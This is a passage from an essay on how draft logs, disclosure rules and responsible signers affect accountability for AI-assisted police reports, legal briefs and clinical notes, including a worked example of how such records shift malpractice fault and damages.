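Yet a month later the department asked vendors for information about tools that help officers write reports (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The law has evidently not deterred San Diego permanently, but one department is weak evidence of the law's effect across the state.

There seems to be no published study of whether reports became more accurate, and no reported case in which a saved draft settled who wrote a false sentence. It is early for either, since most of the relevant prosecutions began this year. A defendant who accepts a plea bargain because of a report may also never see the draft.

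Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, avoided the question by refusing police narratives that AI helped to write. Their policy predates California's law, and they said they hoped to rely on such reports in the future.

### Taking responsibility instead of disclosing

Other rule-makers have asked for a responsible person but not for the disclosure. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which later decided *Fletcher*, proposed that everyone filing a brief certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft it or that a human had checked the accuracy of all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. A false certificate could have led to sanctions.

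The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. It reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct.

*Fletcher* is a fairly good test of that decision. The court held the signer responsible and punished her without the rule. A certificate might have saved some time, because she would have had to address her use of AI before anyone found the false quotations. But lawyers who do not open the cases they cite would probably sign a certificate just as carelessly, and the certificate would not have shown who or what wrote the quotations.

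Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the rule's start date. The amendments proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 would delay other parts of the Act but leave this exemption unchanged.

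Briefs and clinical notes fall outside this rule because nobody publishes them to inform the public, but a consultant's report on a government programme could fall within it. Under the exemption, a firm in Deloitte's position could leave out any mention of AI if someone had properly reviewed the report. If the reviewers had missed invented references, the firm would presumably argue that they had still reviewed the text, and it would need a record to prove it. A publisher that relies on the exemption therefore has reason to keep an approval record, even if nobody sees an authorship record.

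The better approach depends on whether other people can check the document. Opposing lawyers can look up every case cited in a brief, so they lose little if they never learn which sentences came from a chatbot. A person accused of a crime can often check a police report only against the officer's word and any camera footage. California's combination of a signature, disclosure and a saved draft suits police reports, and it would suit clinical notes for the same reason.

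### The $400,000 case with three different records

In the original case, the jury assigned 50 percent of the fault to the doctor, 30 percent to the hospital and 20 percent to the tool maker, which could pay only $20,000. Each of the three records below changes the evidence, and the new percentages are only plausible guesses at how a jury might respond.

In one version, the log shows that the scribe wrote the line and that the doctor signed the whole note six seconds after opening it. The clinic's timetable shows that the hospital allowed him 30 seconds per note. A jury might cut his share to 30 percent and raise the hospital's to 50.

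In another case, the scribe's draft correctly said that the doctor would wait for the scan, but the doctor changed it to say that he had given the injection. Neither the software nor the hospital's failure to warn staff about missed corrections contributed to the harm here, so the doctor bears all the fault.

In the last version, the scribe wrote the false line and linked it to the words "That's your injection done" as its source. Those words came from the patient's previous visit, when a nurse had vaccinated her. The log shows that the doctor opened the link before signing, and he says he concluded that a nurse had given the blood thinner. A jury might assign 50 percent of the fault to the maker, 30 percent to the doctor, who could have asked the nurse, and 20 percent to the hospital.

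The table assumes that the doctor is independent, that his insurance covers his share, and that each party owes only its own share.

| Evidence | Fault: doctor / hospital / maker | Doctor pays | Hospital pays | Maker pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdict | 50 / 30 / 20 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Accepted unread, 30 seconds a note | 30 / 50 / 20 | $120,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
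| Typed by the doctor | 100 / 0 / 0 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wrong source link | 30 / 20 / 50 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |

The doctor owes between $120,000 and $400,000, depending on what the record shows about how the error arose. The patient recovers the most if the doctor typed the error himself and the least if the software misled him, because the software's maker has almost no money. Her lawyer may therefore not welcome a record that traces the error to the software.

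Joint and several liability reduces the record's effect on what the doctor pays. With the wrong link, he and the hospital would have to cover the $180,000 that the maker can't pay, in proportion to their fault. He would pay $228,000 in total, compared with $237,500 under the original verdict, so evidence that cut his share of the fault from 50 percent to 30 would save him only $9,500.

If the hospital employs the doctor, proof about the schedule doesn't change what the hospital owes the patient. The proof lowers the doctor's share from 50 percent to 30 and raises the hospital's from 30 to 50, but the hospital owes both shares, which total $320,000 either way.

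Evidence that reduces the damages a doctor pays can also make discipline more likely. The six-second signature helps him with a jury that has seen the timetable, but it also proves that he signed a note he had not read. A medical board might take that more seriously than a typing mistake that cost him $400,000.

The schedule matters as much as the log, but a sentence-level record doesn't include it. A jury that saw only the six seconds in the log might well raise the doctor's share above 50 percent. If a hospital keeps detailed logs of its doctors but discards its old timetables, it will have good evidence against the doctors but little about its own responsibility.

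### What the records cost

Logs will often show that signers did very little. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), which tested a system that helps people find faults in AI models, reports that when software could draft their reports, people submitted 150 of 160 without changing a word. A signer may leave a draft unedited because it is good, but an opposing lawyer will not present it that way.

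Signers who know their edits are recorded may edit for show. Draft One lets police agencies require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words before submitting a report, and moving words counts as a change. An officer could meet the target by rearranging paragraphs without checking any facts, and the report would then look more like the officer's own work.

A full log of a lawyer's work with a chatbot could hurt the client, because questions about the weakest part of the case would be very useful to the other side. US courts generally protect what lawyers prepare for litigation, but a lawyer who relies on the log to prove careful work may have to disclose some of it. A judge can limit what the other side sees by reading the log privately or by asking only for the entries about the disputed quotation.

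Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give the defence evidence that favours the accused, and an AI draft that contradicts the signed report may qualify. This is a burden on prosecutors, but the draft's possible value to the defence is also the best reason to keep it.

Patients lose some privacy when hospitals keep recordings, which can include relatives and remarks that never reach the note. Keeping the scribe's draft is much less intrusive, because most of its contents are already in the chart. The draft alone would show whether the scribe or the doctor introduced an error. A hospital that can't justify storing audio for years could keep every draft, delete the audio on a schedule, and stop the deletion when a patient complains.

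Logs also let managers watch their staff. Ye warns that detailed records can enable surveillance and crude judgments about effort, and cites Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness. A hospital can still check fairly how quickly its doctors sign notes if it looks at patterns across the clinic and changes the schedule before it considers disciplining anyone.

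Finally, readers may start to trust the sentences that a person wrote. In the knee example, the wrong statement about ulcers came from the doctor, who had pasted it from an older note. A reviewer who checked only the scribe's sentences would have missed it.

The risk is greater in police reports. Draft One works from sound, so an officer has to add anything that only the officer saw or smelled, such as a clenched fist or alcohol on someone's breath. Those details can decide whether an arrest or a use of force was lawful. There is often no recording to check them against, and the officer may have a personal interest in how they are described. A log that marks these details as human-written is accurate, but a defence lawyer should look at them first.
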